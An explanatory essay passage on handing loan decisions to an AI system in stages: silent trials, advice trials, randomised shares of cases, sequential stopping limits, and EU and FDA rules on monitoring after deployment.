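Being able to change course lowers the threshold for delegating. Suppose the AI system has a 60% chance of being better and would decide 1,000 of these loans a year. If the bank commits to it for five years, it can expect 50 extra defaults. If the bank could find out after one year whether the system was worse, and take the work back if so, it could expect 10 extra defaults in the first year and 120 fewer over the next four. With real five-year loans, the bank can't be certain after one year, so the benefit of being able to change course is smaller. The bank also loses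 that benefit if it dismisses its loan officers, and it can't recall the loans it has already made.

### Widening the AI system's role in stages

#### Running silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the AI system decides live cases but nobody acts on its decisions. The records in the lending example came from a trial like this. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at a children's hospital, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and later compared them with the actual stays.

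Silent running is good at catching failures that a backtest misses. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random affected infant above a random unaffected one, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had changed. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

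*AI as an intervention* points out that a silent trial can also measure an early outcome without affecting anyone's care. But a lender can't use one to find out whether the applicants whom only the AI system approves would repay.

#### Giving advice

Next, the bank can show the AI system's recommendations to some officers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda, a group of clinics, did this with an AI system that flags possible errors. Penda gave the system to about half of its clinicians, in effect at random. For the rest, the system ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown, so Penda could compare similar visits in both groups. Live use also revealed that slow computers often delayed the alerts, a problem earlier testing had missed.

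Like any trial of advice, this doesn't show how well the AI system decides alone.

#### Deciding a share of the cases

The bank can then let the AI system make the final choice in some disagreement cases, picked at random. The bank can set the share according to how much it can afford to lose. If a worse system would lose the bank 500,000 by deciding all of a year's disagreement cases, and the bank can accept a loss of 100,000, the share should be at most 20%.

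*MetaRoute-Bench* suggests starting with low-risk tasks. This limits the damage from mistakes, but the bank may learn little about harder cases. At the car lender, testing only simple loans would have missed most of the machine's advantage.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, advises against full use until the operator has tested the monitoring and the procedure for returning to the old system. For the bank, that could mean handing a week's applications back to its officers to see whether they can still handle them.

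### Why some cases must stay random

If the AI system takes over every case, the bank stops lending to applicants whom only the officer would approve. The bank can still see whether the AI system's loans default more often than before, but it can't tell whether the system or the economy got worse.

Continued random allocation prevents this, and the harm it does can be small. Suppose 10,000 applications like those in the lending example arrive every year. If the AI system is better, leaving a random 10% of the disagreement cases with the officer causes about five extra defaults a year. But evidence accumulates more slowly than with an even split, under which the bank makes 500 loans a year in each disagreement group and reaches the 900 it needs in each within two years. With a 90–10 split, it makes only 100 loans a year to applicants whom only the officer approves. It needs about 550 of those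 rather than 900, because the other group is much larger, but making them takes five and a half years.

The bank can increase the AI system's share as the evidence improves, but it must then compare loans made in the same period. Suppose the AI system and the officer decide equally well, and the loans they make in cases where they disagree default at 15% in a good year and 25% in a bad one. If the AI system decides 20% of these cases in the good year and 80% in the bad one, its overall default rate will be 23% and the officer's 17%. Comparing them within each year, or weighting each loan by the recorded probability, removes this false difference.

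### Checking results as they arrive

If the bank stopped at the first significant result of five yearly tests, its false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 14%.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) shows how early results can mislead by simulating a trial of two equally good treatments. With 143 patients in each group, one group had 45 successes and the other had 29, a gap of 11 percentage points that was significant at the 5% level. By the end of the trial, the gap had shrunk to 4.5 points and was no longer significant.

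The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. O'Brien–Fleming limits, named after two statisticians, are very strict at first and end close to the ordinary standard. At look k out of K, the observed gap divided by its standard error must exceed

C × √(K / k)

where C is about 2.04 for five looks. Suppose the bank plans for 900 finished loans in each disagreement group and checks after every 180. If about 17.5% of these loans default overall, it needs the following gaps:

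| Finished loans in each group | Significance level required | Gap in default rates required |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.00001 | 18.3 points |
| 360 | 0.0013 | 9.1 points |
| 540 | 0.008 | 6.1 points |
| 720 | 0.023 | 4.6 points |
| 900 | 0.041 | 3.7 points |

If the true gap is five points, the comparison would usually run until at least the fourth look. Pocock limits use the same significance level, about 0.016, at all five looks, which makes it easier to stop early but harder to reach a verdict at the later looks. O'Brien–Fleming limits require only a slightly larger maximum sample than a test with no early looks. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, a study of online experiments, reports that adding one early look raised the maximum sample from 500 in each group to at most 519.

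These limits are for ending the comparison, and the bank can change the AI system's share of cases before reaching them. It can give the system most of the cases once the probability is above two thirds, while the random comparison continues. If early results are bad, it may want to cut the share on weaker evidence than it would need to raise it, because a worse system does more damage than a better one does good. Ciolino and colleagues recommend that an outside board review early results and treat the limits as guidance, considering them with everything else it knows about the trial.

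Long delays make early stopping less useful. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that planned to enroll 690 patients and measured disability after 90 days. It stopped early because the treatment was clearly working. By then, 221 patients had enrolled and 174 had results. With five-year loans and an even split, the bank would have made all 1,800 loans before the first one reached full term. Stopping early would still let the bank change who decides the next applications.

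Schüürhuis, Wassmer and colleagues (2024), in *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses*, studied designs for trials with late outcomes in which researchers first decide whether to stop adding patients, then wait for the outstanding results before testing for a difference. These designs performed only slightly better than ordinary ones, so Schüürhuis and colleagues suggest choosing whichever is more practical.

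### Who pays for waiting

The blocked-kidney model shows why it can be right to wait. Clinicians using its first version would have been relying on guesses, and silent running exposed the problem without harming anyone. For the bank, six months of silent running would lead to about 14 avoidable defaults at the 86% estimate, which is a small loss in return for protection against a similar failure.

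Waiting five years for a full verdict is much more expensive. At the same estimate, it would cause about 140 avoidable defaults, costing about 700,000. It also harms applicants, which is easy to overlook. Because both deciders approve the same number of people, each avoidable default also means a wrongful refusal. Over the five years, waiting causes 250 wrongful refusals if the AI system is better and prevents 500 if it is worse.

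*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a silent trial that illustrates this harm. In September 2022, researchers used a model to list 100 people at high risk of becoming homeless, while the existing process continued to decide who got help with rent. Over the next year, 22 people on the list used homelessness services. The researchers counted 17 people who would have received help under the model, but who never asked for assistance, received none and became homeless.

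That doesn't prove waiting made 17 people homeless. Some might have lost their homes even with the money, and helping them from a fixed budget would have left less for others. The researchers planned a randomised trial to find out whether the assistance works. Such a trial is often better than either waiting or switching completely, because some people get the new system's help while the researchers learn.

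### What the rules require after deployment

#### The EU AI Act

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the EU's AI Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament, obligations for high-risk AI systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider is normally the developer, and a bank that builds its own system also counts as a provider. Financial institutions can include this monitoring in the processes that financial law already requires. The European Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan. Providers must still have a plan, and the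 Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

Providers must use the monitoring to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article on monitoring doesn't mention comparing the system with human deciders, so a provider could comply without learning whether the system decides better than a loan officer. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a lending system could count as a serious incident, but decisions slightly worse than a loan officer's probably wouldn't.

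#### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers plan changes to an AI device in advance. It issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, writes that a plan should contain the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. This list does not include a comparison with clinicians. Once the FDA has accepted a plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each, though Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes still need one. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not legally enforceable.

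Broader FDA guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is one of the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. It discusses assessing them somewhat as doctors are assessed, with a test of knowledge and skills followed by evidence from clinical use. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this evidence could range from past patient records and silent running to a randomised study. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is neither draft guidance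 nor policy.

According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. That would get useful devices to patients sooner. Monitoring only the patients a device treats can show that its results are getting worse, but not whether clinicians would have done better. To find that out, hospitals would have to keep a comparable group of patients whose care the device doesn't influence.
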